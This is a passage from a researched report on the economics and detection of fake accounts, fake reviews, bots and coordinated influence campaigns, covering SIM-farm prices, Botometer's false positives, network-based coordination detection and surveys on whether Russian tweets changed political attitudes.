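Platforms that deleted fake accounts did not always remove the engagement those accounts had produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, deleted 55% of the accounts and none of the engagement. Deleting an account but leaving its likes does not affect a customer who only wants a larger number under a post, but someone who spent months making the account a believable persona loses that work.

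Prices stayed low despite the improvement. In 2025, €10 bought 156,000 views on X. Individual accounts cost from less than one euro cent on Instagram to about 72 cents on VKontakte. An earlier NATO StratCom COE investigation found these services on the open internet at lower prices than on the dark web, so customers did not need special knowledge to find a seller.

### What a phone number cost in 2025

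Most platforms now text a code to anyone who opens an account. Sellers get around this with farms of thousands of SIM cards, and charge a fee to receive the code. Researchers at Cambridge track these fees daily for more than 500 platforms, and described the results in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025).

The price of a verification depends more on the country than on most other factors. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. SIM cards are expensive in Japan and Australia, and people have to show photo ID to buy one.

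Prices also varied by platform. The global average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. A US number for WhatsApp cost about $3, The Jerusalem Post reports.

These are average asking prices, weighted toward sellers with more stock, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. They do not show what buyers paid or whether the verification worked. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If both charged 8 cents and gave no refunds, a working verification would cost about 38 cents from the first seller and 9 cents from the second. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of phone number. Platforms have learned to block many cheap virtual numbers, but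 a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that influence operations need local phone numbers on messaging apps because users can see which country a number comes from, whereas a Facebook account registered in Russia can easily be used to post about an American election. This is plausible, but the buyers cannot be identified from prices alone, and they may have included ordinary scammers.

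Phone verification has not become more expensive to evade since the first of these studies. In 2013, Thomas and colleagues saw sellers offering verification for 10 to 25 cents. Twelve years later, the average price for the largest social networks was about 10 cents or less, even before adjusting for inflation. The Japanese and Australian prices suggest that rules on SIM cards can raise the price. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

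### The cost of an account that lasts

Prices give some idea of how much of this trade better text could affect. In a 2022 NATO test used by the Cambridge index, €10 bought either 10,000 likes or 200 comments, which is a tenth of a cent per like and 5 cents per comment. Both need an account, so the difference must cover the writing and anything else that makes comments harder to supply, such as a higher risk of removal. A language model could save some of the 5 cents per comment, but nothing on likes, follows or votes, because they involve no writing.

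For an operator who writes messages, the cost of identity per message depends mostly on how long the account survives. If a US WhatsApp number costs $3 to verify and is banned after ten messages, identity costs 30 cents per message, even if the text is free. If the number lasts for 1,000 messages, identity costs 0.3 cents per message. Better writing helps an account last longer only where bad writing would have exposed it. It does not disguise a virtual phone number, an internet address that has already registered a hundred accounts, or a group of accounts that all post in the same minute.

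## Could fakes be recognised from their text or their accounts?

The value of fluent writing to an operator depends partly on how well people and software can spot fakes from their text. Kao found the template behind the net neutrality comments by clustering more than a million versions of one letter. Clustering is little use against a fake hotel review, which its author may write once and never reuse.

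### Four hundred reviews at a dollar each

Researchers who wanted to train software on fake reviews first had to know which reviews were fake. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) commissioned their own fakes for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, a dollar each to praise one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Each worker received the hotel's name and website, and was asked to imagine that a boss in its marketing department wanted a realistic fake review. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which they considered more likely to be fake, but they could only presume that the rest were genuine.

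The classifier counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each review. It learned a weight for each one, positive if it was typical of genuine reviews and negative if it was typical of fakes, and added up the weights. Every test used hotels that were not in the training data. The classifier was 88.4% accurate with single words alone and 89.8% accurate in its best version, which also used word pairs and psychological categories of words.

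People did much worse. Three students each read 160 of the reviews, half of them fake, and got 62%, 57% and 53% right. Only the first did significantly better than guessing. All three were too trusting, and one labelled fewer than 12% of the reviews as fake.

Genuine guests tended to mention bathrooms, floors, prices and the location. The paid writers more often mentioned a husband, a vacation or a business trip, and used words such as "luxury". Ott and colleagues link this to research showing that liars struggle to invent spatial details. The difference may also reflect what the writers knew, since workers who had only a website to work from had probably never seen the hotel's bathrooms.

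### The same method on Yelp

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tested the method on Yelp reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. They treated the reviews that Yelp had filtered out as fake and the others as genuine, and used equal numbers of each. Their classifier was 89% accurate on the commissioned reviews, so they had evidently reproduced the method correctly, but it was only 64% to 69% accurate on the Yelp reviews. When they trained it on the commissioned reviews and tested it on Yelp's, accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, barely better than chance.

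A comparison of word frequencies helps explain the gap. In the commissioned data, the fake and genuine reviews used noticeably different vocabulary throughout. On Yelp, the difference was less than half as large by a standard measure, and a few hundred words accounted for most of it. For example, the filtered hotel reviews overused "us", "price", "feel" and "nice", but otherwise were worded much like the rest.

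Commissioned fakes misled researchers because the workers who wrote them were poor substitutes for people who fake reviews in earnest. The workers had little reason to do a good job for a dollar, and they didn't know the hotel. An owner who praises his own hotel knows its rooms, and the paid Amazon reviewers had received the product. Ott and colleagues' classifier may also have scored well partly by telling two groups of writers apart, because all the fakes came from Mechanical Turk and all the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor.

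Mukherjee and colleagues had more success with what reviewers did than with what they wrote. They measured five things:

- the most reviews a person had posted in one day
- the share of their reviews that were positive
- the average length of their reviews
- how far their ratings differed from other people's
- how similar their reviews were to each other

Three-quarters of the reviewers with a filtered review had posted at least six reviews in a single day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three in a day. Measures of this kind alone gave an accuracy of about 83%, and adding word pairs raised it to 86% for restaurants.

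The 86% measures how often the classifier agreed with Yelp, not how often it caught a fake. Yelp keeps its method secret, and Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that it relies on behaviour. If it does, behaviour would predict Yelp's decisions well even if many of those decisions were wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues had realistic reviews but no proof of which ones were fake. Ott and colleagues had that proof, but their fakes were unrealistic.

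### How Botometer scored an account

An account's history offers much more evidence than a single text. The most popular tool for examining Twitter accounts was Botometer, which the studies of bots and false stories had relied on. Its developers released it in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. According to *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016), the tool handled over a million requests in less than two years.

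Botometer downloaded an account's profile and recent tweets and converted them into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) lists six groups of these features: profile, friends, network, timing, language and sentiment. The features included the account's age and the number of adjectives in its tweets.

A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, then turned the features into a score. Each tree applied a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account was less than a month old, and then classified the account as "bot" or "human". If 70 out of 100 trees classified it as "bot", the raw score was 0.7. Many users mistook this for a 70% chance that the account was a bot, an error the tool's developers explain in *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023).

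The third version therefore added an estimate of the actual probability, using Bayes' rule:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

P(bot), the share of all accounts that are bots, strongly affects the chance that an account with a given score is a bot. Suppose a score is four times as common among bots as among people. An account with that score has an 80% chance of being a bot if half of all accounts are bots, 41% if 15% are (the share Botometer assumed), and 17% if 5% are.

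The trees learned from accounts that were already labelled. The first version used a single collection, whose bots were spam accounts that researchers had attracted with decoys in 2009 and 2010. Later versions added followers bought from sellers, accounts that openly identified as bots, celebrities, and accounts that people had sorted by hand. The fourth version had a separate forest for each type of bot, because different types have different distinguishing features. Fake followers, for instance, often follow far more accounts than follow them back.

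*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites a test AUC of 0.99 for the tool's fourth version, which means the tool would score a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen person 99% of the time.

### How a 90% accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, and it depends on how common bots are as well as on how good the detector is. In 2022 Twitter put fakes and spammers at fewer than 5% of accounts, according to Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022). Suppose that 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector is right about 90% of the bots and 90% of the people. It flags 450 of the 500 bots, but also 950 of the 9,500 people:

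450 / (450 + 950) = 32%

The same detector does much better where bots are common:

| Share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 850 | 61% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of bots and people, as in the top row, and then use them in conditions closer to the bottom rows. In the 5% case, a study that counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 14% of all accounts were bots, almost three times the true figure.

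Review classifiers have the same weakness. Yelp had filtered about 14% of the restaurant reviews that Mukherjee and colleagues collected. If their classifiers had the same error rates on that natural mix as on the balanced one, about 23% of the reviews flagged using word pairs would be ones Yelp had filtered. Using word pairs and behaviour together would raise that to about 47%.

### Politicians, doctors and a golden retriever

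In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested the third version of Botometer on 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They deliberately chose mostly easy cases, such as members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament and bots that described themselves as bots. They counted an account as a bot if it scored above 0.76, the threshold Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had used in a study of German parties' Twitter followers.

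If 15% of accounts were bots, 59% of the accounts flagged across the whole test set would be bots, and the tool would miss about 80% of the bots. With German politicians as the only humans in the test, 24% of the flagged accounts would be bots. The scores also changed over time. In the main group of self-described bots, 27% crossed the threshold at least once during the three months, so a study's result could depend on the day the researchers ran the tool.

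Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged as bots and found automation in only one account, where the politician's Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged in real studies. Keller and Klinger had reported that 9.9% of the German parties' followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts, spread evenly through the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once.

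They also obtained the list from a study of vaccine tweets by Adam Dunn and colleagues, which had counted almost 198,000 accounts as bots. Of the 121 they could check, 116 showed no sign of automation, and the other five were harmless, including a Dutch feed of research jobs. The supposed bots included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever that used the word "vaccinations".

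Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that using Botometer to count bots is circular. Researchers choose the score above which an account counts as a bot, so those who expect many bots can set it low and find many. Botometer's built-in assumption that 15% of accounts are bots doesn't solve this, since that figure came from an earlier version of the same tool.

Their samples show that most of the flagged accounts were people, but they don't rule out malicious bots. If 2.4% of the accounts on the vaccine list, or roughly 4,800, were malicious bots, a sample of 121 would still miss them all about one time in 20. Eleven more accounts in the sample had disappeared before anyone could inspect them, and Twitter may have suspended some for abuse. A manual check can also miss a well-disguised account, or one like the hijacked Turkish accounts, whose operators had deleted the incriminating tweets.

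These errors weaken some earlier findings about bots, including that false news still spread more than true news on Twitter after researchers removed accounts classified as bots. If many of those accounts belonged to people, removing them was a poor test of what bots had contributed.

### A 98% accurate detector of earthquakes

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for the cause of such failures in the labelled collections that researchers use to train and test bot detectors. In one of the most popular collections, they could separate bots from people with 98% accuracy by checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake". Its compilers later confirmed that the human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters. In another collection, checking only whether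 Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, within five points of the best published result. The labellers had automatically counted verified accounts as human.

A sophisticated classifier can rely on the same accidental clues without anyone noticing. To check for this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on nine of ten collections and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each collection in turn. On seven of the ten, the average of the accuracies for bots and for people was 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 77% to 84% on the other three, but those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. As with the commissioned hotel reviews, high accuracy in the original test mostly showed that the bots and the people came from different sources.

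Botometer's developers accept much of this. Yang and colleagues write that accuracy declines when accounts differ from the training data, and that the best solution is for researchers to label accounts from their own topic and train a new classifier. Failing that, they recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups, or checking whether a result holds at several thresholds. Two of them contributed to *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which criticises "widespread biases, hyped results, and misconceptions" in the field. Elon Musk cited Botometer in the 2022 lawsuit over buying Twitter, as evidence that the company had understated its bots. One of Botometer's creators told reporters that Musk's figures were meaningless, according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

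Not all of the proposed remedies work. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against comparing distributions, because these can differ greatly between two groups with the same share of bots. They say the fourth version performs better overall, but think it still has too little training data in other languages. Its separate forests for each type of bot don't solve the problem that Hays and colleagues found, because even among bots of the same type, a few simple questions could reveal which collection an account came from.

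Botometer was more useful for choosing accounts to examine by hand than for counting bots. Yang and colleagues also point to methods that look for accounts acting together, which can catch accounts that seem normal on their own.

### Detecting AI-written text

Software that detects AI-written text has a narrower task than a review classifier, because it only has to recognise how the words were produced, not whether they are honest. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used a commercial detector, Pangram, on 29,996 texts from American candidates' websites, emails and X accounts between 2023 and 2025. Pangram flagged 7.6% as wholly or partly AI-generated.

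They chose Pangram partly because independent evaluations had found that it rarely flags human writing and often outperforms its rivals. But they treat its output as an estimate, since its accuracy varies with a text's length, genre and subject. Even a small error rate matters when most of the texts are human. Pangram flagged 8.2% of 15,714 X posts, or about 1,290. If it wrongly flags 1% of human posts, about 150 of those are mistakes, and if it wrongly flags 5%, about 750 are, which is more than half. Running the detector on similar campaign posts from before 2019 would show which rate is more accurate, because candidates could not have used today's language models to write them.

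Length is a bigger obstacle. Pangram needs at least 70 tokens (words or word fragments), or roughly 50 English words, and works best on complete sentences and more than 100 words. The commissioned hotel reviews averaged 116 words, so many would have been long enough. But tweets were limited to 140 characters until late 2017, about half the minimum, and a comment such as "I love China" contains too little text for any detector to judge reliably.

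The share of AI-written text that Pangram misses is harder to estimate. Campaign finance reports showed that 129 of the candidates had paid for AI tools, and the researchers' text and image detectors found nothing in the material from 48% of them. That figure is not a miss rate, because most of the tools were for contacting voters or for logistics, and a campaign can also use a chatbot to edit a speech without leaving much for a detector to find.

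### After Twitter closed its data

Botometer and the studies that exposed its errors depended on free access to Twitter's data. Botometer's fourth version needed an account's 200 most recent tweets and its recent mentions. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested data on more than 4,000 accounts every day for three months, and Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded more than half a million followers. Facebook had never shared data on individual accounts so freely, which is one reason so much of the research is about Twitter.

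Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, after Musk had bought the company. Yang and colleagues report that many research projects stopped or went on hold, including studies of spammers and bots. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, but when Yang and colleagues wrote, they could not tell whether this would work in practice.

Some research on X continues. Gueorguieva and colleagues, for example, collected candidates' posts through an outside service, but they already knew whose accounts they wanted. Anyone looking for unknown bots needs a broad sample of accounts, including ordinary ones, to find the bots and to measure how often a detector mistakes people for bots. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review, still lists flawed methods and increasingly well-disguised bots among the field's problems. The newest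 of the public collections that Hays and colleagues examined dates from 2020, so a detector trained on them would have no examples from after ChatGPT's release.

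## How were coordinated networks found?

Bot detectors score one account at a time, but an astroturfing campaign needs many accounts that push the same message. Researchers therefore also began to compare accounts. Several accounts are unlikely to take turns using the same usernames by coincidence, though one user changing a username is unremarkable, as Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. Such comparisons can catch accounts run by paid staff as well as by software. They also usually need no labelled examples of bots and people, which were the weak point of the bot detectors.

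### Truthy and the 2010 midterms

Ratkiewicz and colleagues built Truthy, an early system for studying groups of accounts, to follow political messages on Twitter before the American midterm elections of 2010. They looked at how messages spread, not at their content. Between 14 September and 27 October, the system processed about 305 million tweets and kept 600,000 that concerned the elections and contained a hashtag, username, link or phrase popular enough to track.

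For each of these items, Truthy drew a network of accounts. It added an arrow from A to B when B retweeted A or A mentioned B, and gave the arrow more weight each time this recurred. The clearest sign of a fake was a heavy link between two accounts. One account, @PeaceKaren_25, posted over 10,000 tweets in four months, nearly all supporting Republican candidates. Another, @HopeMarie_25, retweeted all of @PeaceKaren_25's tweets and wrote none of its own. The researchers also found about ten bots smearing Chris Coons, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Delaware. The bots used different hashtags to disguise their duplicate tweets, but the researchers noticed them by checking which accounts had introduced the messages.

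Ratkiewicz and colleagues then trained a classifier on 366 items, of which human reviewers had judged 61 to be astroturfing. It was 92.6% accurate, though a program that called everything legitimate would have scored 83%. It caught 45 of the 61 fakes and raised 11 false alarms, so its precision was

45 / (45 + 11) = 80%

A second version of the classifier was 96.4% accurate on a rebalanced set. Some fakes must have appeared in that set more than once, so the classifier may have been tested on items it had been trained on. The reviewers had also been asked to look for signs such as accounts that only retweeted each other, which is close to what the classifier measured. Its accuracy therefore shows how often it agreed with the reviewers more than how well it found proven campaigns.

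### From shared posts to suspicious groups

Two accounts run by the same person may never retweet or mention each other. Later researchers dealt with this by linking accounts that did the same things, whether or not they had any contact. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers on coordination and found that most used some version of this method:

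1. **Choose a trace.** Researchers list what each account shared and when, such as links, images or retweets, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. **Give rare items more weight.** Millions of people share a famous video, so two accounts that both did so have little in common.
3. **Calculate the similarity of every pair of accounts.**
4. **Keep only the strongest links.**
5. **Inspect the groups that remain.** Somebody has to read the posts and look for an innocent explanation.

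Here is an invented example with four accounts from a dataset of 1,000. Each account shared four posts, once each. The weight of a post is log₁₀(1,000 / number of accounts that shared it).

| Post | Accounts sharing it | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral video | 500 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Election story | 100 | 1 | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Weather warning | 100 | 1 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
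| Obscure post 1 | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | | |
| Obscure post 2 | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | | |
| Recipe | 10 | 2 | | | Yes | |
| Match report | 10 | 2 | | | | Yes |

A and B have three posts in common, and so do C and D. A simple count would treat the two pairs as equally suspicious. Cosine similarity, a common measure, takes the weights into account. It multiplies the two accounts' weights for each post they share, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the accounts' lists of weights. It runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical behaviour:

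A and B: (0.3² + 2² + 2²) / (0.3² + 1² + 2² + 2²) = 8.09 / 9.09 = 0.89

C and D: (0.3² + 1² + 1²) / (0.3² + 1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.09 / 6.09 = 0.34

The other four pairs score about 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, only the link between A and B remains. The score suggests that their overlap is not chance, but A and B could be sock puppets or just two members of the same chess club.

The results depend heavily on the choice of threshold. When Pacheco and colleagues compared retweets, they kept the strongest 0.5% of links, a rule that always leaves some links, even in a dataset with no campaign. A better test would compare the links with those that independent users would produce by chance, but Mannocci and colleagues say the field still lacks an agreed model of chance and that researchers typically pick thresholds arbitrarily.

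Many researchers also count a match only if both accounts acted within a set time of each other. The studies in the review used limits from one second to 11 days. A short limit picks out people or programs acting on the same instruction, while a long one also includes strangers who read the same news.

### Five kinds of trace

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of behaviour on Twitter.

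| Trace | Data | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Shared usernames | 1.9 million usernames from Botometer's records | 7,879 accounts that had used the same names as others |
| Similar images | 2,945 accounts tweeting about the Hong Kong protests | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
| Hashtags in the same order | Tweets around the 2018 US midterms | 1,809 accounts |
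| Same retweets | 11,669 accounts tweeting about the White Helmets, a volunteer group in the Syrian war | Groups both for and against the volunteers |
| Posts in the same half-hours | 887,239 accounts tweeting about cryptocurrencies | Accounts that seemed to be talking up coins, and unrelated spammers |

In one group, six accounts took turns using seven usernames. Some names sounded pro-Trump and others anti-Trump, and the accounts appeared to be collecting donations from both sides. A separate study, *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer, 2020), found tactics that ranged from small groups repeating one text to dozens of accounts working in sync to spread the same stories from several news sites.

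The researchers could compare bot scores in three of the five cases. In two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. Even allowing for Botometer's errors, searching only for bots would probably have missed many of these accounts.

The largest group in one day's hashtag data had 404 members. They tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a message calling for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. One program produced all the tweets, but it posted on behalf of its users, who may have signed up because they agreed with the message, so they were not obviously deceiving anyone.

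### Campaigns from many countries

Unlike Pacheco and colleagues, Schoch and colleagues had an independent list of the accounts they were trying to find. They collected every campaign Twitter had released by February 2021 and the South Korean operation known from court records, 46 in all, and analysed the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked accounts that posted the same message within a minute of each other, but counted matching retweets only if there were at least ten.

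Schoch and colleagues' method found 74% of campaign accounts on average. To check whether it also flagged ordinary users, they drew comparison groups for several campaigns from users in the same country with similar levels of activity. One group had used the campaign's hashtags during the same days. In the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, the method found more than 80% of the Russian accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the comparison users.

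That error rate would probably be higher in a full search of Twitter. The method flags an account if it matches any other account in the set, so a larger set gives every user more chances of an accidental match. Genuine users also far outnumber fake ones in most debates, which lowers precision, as it did for the bot detectors.

The links also crossed political lines, connecting Russian accounts that posed as Black Lives Matter activists with others that posed as Trump supporters in a single network. Personas on both sides had used #OscarsSoWhite, a hashtag about the lack of black Oscar nominees. A reader who followed only one side would have had no reason to suspect a connection.

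Another finding makes it less likely that the test was circular. Twitter released its Iranian accounts in batches several months apart, even though accounts in different batches had posted the same messages at the same time. If Twitter had been looking for identical posts, as Schoch and colleagues did, it should have found those accounts together.

### Activists and fans coordinate too

Genuine supporters also repeat slogans and post at the same time. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok inflated the expected turnout at a Trump rally in Tulsa by organising to reserve tickets they did not plan to use. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the teenagers under its rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because they had not used fake accounts or misled Facebook's users.

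Even a close reading of the posts doesn't always reveal why accounts are posting the same thing. After the 2020 presidential election, dozens of Twitter users announced in nearly the same words that they were divorcing a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving to another city. Weber and Neumann (2021), in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media*, say this could have been an attempt to undermine trust in the election or just a joke that caught on. Their method ignores the text and uses timing and actions such as retweets and mentions to find accounts that do ordinary things together unusually often, but it can't reveal the motive either.

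In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) measured how much genuine coordination interferes with detecting disinformation campaigns. They compared ten state-linked campaigns with four communities that coordinate to different degrees: members of the US Congress, members of the British Parliament, academics and random users. For each day or week, they recorded six kinds of coordination, such as sharing a link within a minute of another member, and trained a classifier on the size and density of the resulting networks.

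The classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 on new activity from campaigns it had been trained on. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases caught, and 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar campaigns and communities, its score fell to 0.71. It caught 88% of the campaign activity, but 40% of its alarms were false. About one in three test cases was campaign activity. When the proportion was only one in nine and the classifier had been trained on two campaigns instead of five, 72% of its alarms were false.

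Members of Congress set off false alarms around the 2019 State of the Union address, as did British MPs on Remembrance Sunday. But seven of the ten days with the most errors had no obvious explanation and fairly little activity. Campaigns also differed from one another and changed over time. According to *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019 rarely shared links at nearly the same time, but later ones did so about as often as a Russian campaign from 2018. A classifier trained on the earlier campaigns would have learned the wrong patterns for detecting the later ones.

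Schoch and colleagues reply that politicians are a poor comparison, because politicians' staff often run their accounts and astroturfers pretend to be ordinary citizens. They describe coordination as a spectrum, with unrelated users at one end, centrally run campaigns at the other and grassroots movements in between. Volunteers pick up messages from each other over time and change the wording, whereas employees often act on the same instruction at the same time. They tested this on #allesindenArm, a German campaign encouraging Covid-19 vaccination, and found that its participants coordinated about as little as random users.

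This supports the argument, but the campaign was an easy case because people wrote personal messages. The gun-control app would have been a much harder case because it sent tweets for hundreds of people from one program. By these measures, it would look centrally run whether or not its users were sincere.

Coordination alone doesn't prove deception. Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harm as separate questions. The teenagers who coordinated on TikTok were authentic, whereas some participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape government surveillance. Under this approach, network analysis produces a list of accounts to investigate, and other evidence has to show who runs them. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* notes that state operations mix managed accounts with real crowds, so even a correct accusation may not apply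 to the whole group.

### What outsiders could not see

Platforms have more evidence about who runs an account. Schoch and colleagues note that Twitter's announcements mentioned IP addresses, information from industry partners and help from law enforcement. A platform can also record the device used to log in. If A and B in the example above always logged in from the same phone, that would be much stronger evidence than two obscure posts.

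Technical records can also mislead, because colleagues in an office often share an IP address, and so do families. Operators also knew they could be traced, which is why the South Korean agents went to internet cafes and the Russians rented servers in the United States.

Investigators with legal powers can also follow contracts and payments, as New York's did with the fake net neutrality comments. This can let them identify a sponsor, which they cannot do from a pattern of posts.

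Outsiders usually have to trust whoever holds these records, as they did with the British vaping consultation. They also have less public data than before, and Mannocci and colleagues warn that shrinking access will make labelled examples even scarcer. Most of the studies in their review concern Twitter.

### Which signals survive rewriting?

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues suspected that an operator might use GPT-2 to paraphrase messages. They expected the paraphrases to keep the same hashtags, because a campaign still has to reach a particular audience. Other signals of coordination depend on wording to varying degrees.

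| Signal | Needs repeated wording? | Innocent cause of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Yes | Share buttons and form letters |
| Similar wording | Partly | Quotations |
| Similar meaning | No | Coverage of the same event |
| Same links, images or retweets | No | Popular posts |
| Same timing | No | Breaking news |
| Same IP address or device | No | Shared homes and offices |

Schoch and colleagues' method uses one signal of each kind. If a language model rewrote every post, identical tweets would no longer give the accounts away, but matching retweets still would, because a retweet reproduces someone else's message unchanged. Nearly half of the South Korean agents' tweets were retweets, so rewriting would have hidden only part of their coordination.

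Recent tests on single accounts and comments suggest the same. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports a test in which researchers altered bots' tweets to match human habits, such as how often people use links and capital letters. A text-based detector's AUC (the measure quoted earlier for Botometer) fell from 0.84 to 0.79. A behaviour-based detector stayed at 0.98 because it did not use the text. The researchers changed only surface features and did not have a language model fully rewrite the tweets.

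*Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a study of trolls in South Korea, used the language model GPT-5 to paraphrase 1,000 comments so thoroughly that they shared almost no phrases with the originals. A classifier that detected attitudes, such as contempt for Korea or praise for another country, scored 0.82 on the basic paraphrases and 0.84 on the originals. GPT-5 was instructed to preserve the meaning, so this is a reasonable test of whether the classifier relied on particular words. But sincere people can hold the same attitudes, so detecting one does not show that a comment is fake.

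*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the most direct test of methods for finding coordinated networks. The researchers inserted machine-written campaigns about invented events into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels, so they knew exactly which channels were fake. They set most of the campaigns in a calm fortnight in July 2025, and three in the two weeks after war broke out between Israel and Iran that June. Software that looked for identical text found every campaign that repeated its posts word for word, but did no better than chance once a language model had reworded them. Checks for shared links and coordinated timing did not depend on the wording, but each helped only when a campaign's channels shared links or coordinated their timing, respectively.

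Comparing the meaning of posts worked for every campaign that posted often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It was much less useful for quieter campaigns, where on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

Making the software more sensitive would have wrongly flagged far more channels in some communities than in others. At a setting that caught 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, it also flagged about 17% of the real channels. It flagged 27% of the real channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups are small, so these percentages are rough. Many of the wrongly flagged channels looked alike because they relayed the same sources, not because they belonged to a secret campaign.

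Combining signals may help, but it has its own problems. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), the same researchers scored six Telegram channels on four signals and concluded that no single signal was enough. Rybar, a pro-Russian channel, came last in the combined ranking although its posts were very similar in meaning, partly because they were in Russian and so shared almost no phrases with those of the English-language channels. The researchers could not check whether the ranking was right because they had no independent proof of which channels were coordinating.

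Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts for every channel, honest or fake. None of the detectors could tell the two apart, because the honest channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as real channels are. This is mainly a flaw in the simulation. But if many real channels started using the same model to write their posts, similar meaning would become weaker evidence of a campaign, while shared logins would be as informative as before.

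## Did fake opinion change minds or official decisions?

Identifying a campaign's accounts does not show whether anyone believed them. "Luisa Haynes", the Russian persona with more than 55,000 followers, may have persuaded thousands of people or nobody. To find out, researchers need to know who saw the fake posts and what those people thought before and after. Two teams obtained this information for the Internet Research Agency's tweets.

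### Surveys of people who saw Russian tweets

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) studied 1,239 American Twitter users, all Republicans or Democrats, who answered the same survey twice about a month apart in late 2017. The researchers used Twitter's data on the Russian accounts to identify which respondents had interacted with them. They found that these interactions had no substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The respondents who had interacted with the accounts were mostly frequent Twitter users with like-minded contacts and a strong interest in politics.

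That survey took place a year after the presidential election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) covered the 2016 campaign itself, using survey answers and Twitter data from nearly 1,500 Americans. They counted the Russian posts that could have appeared in each person's timeline. In the last month of the campaign, the average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

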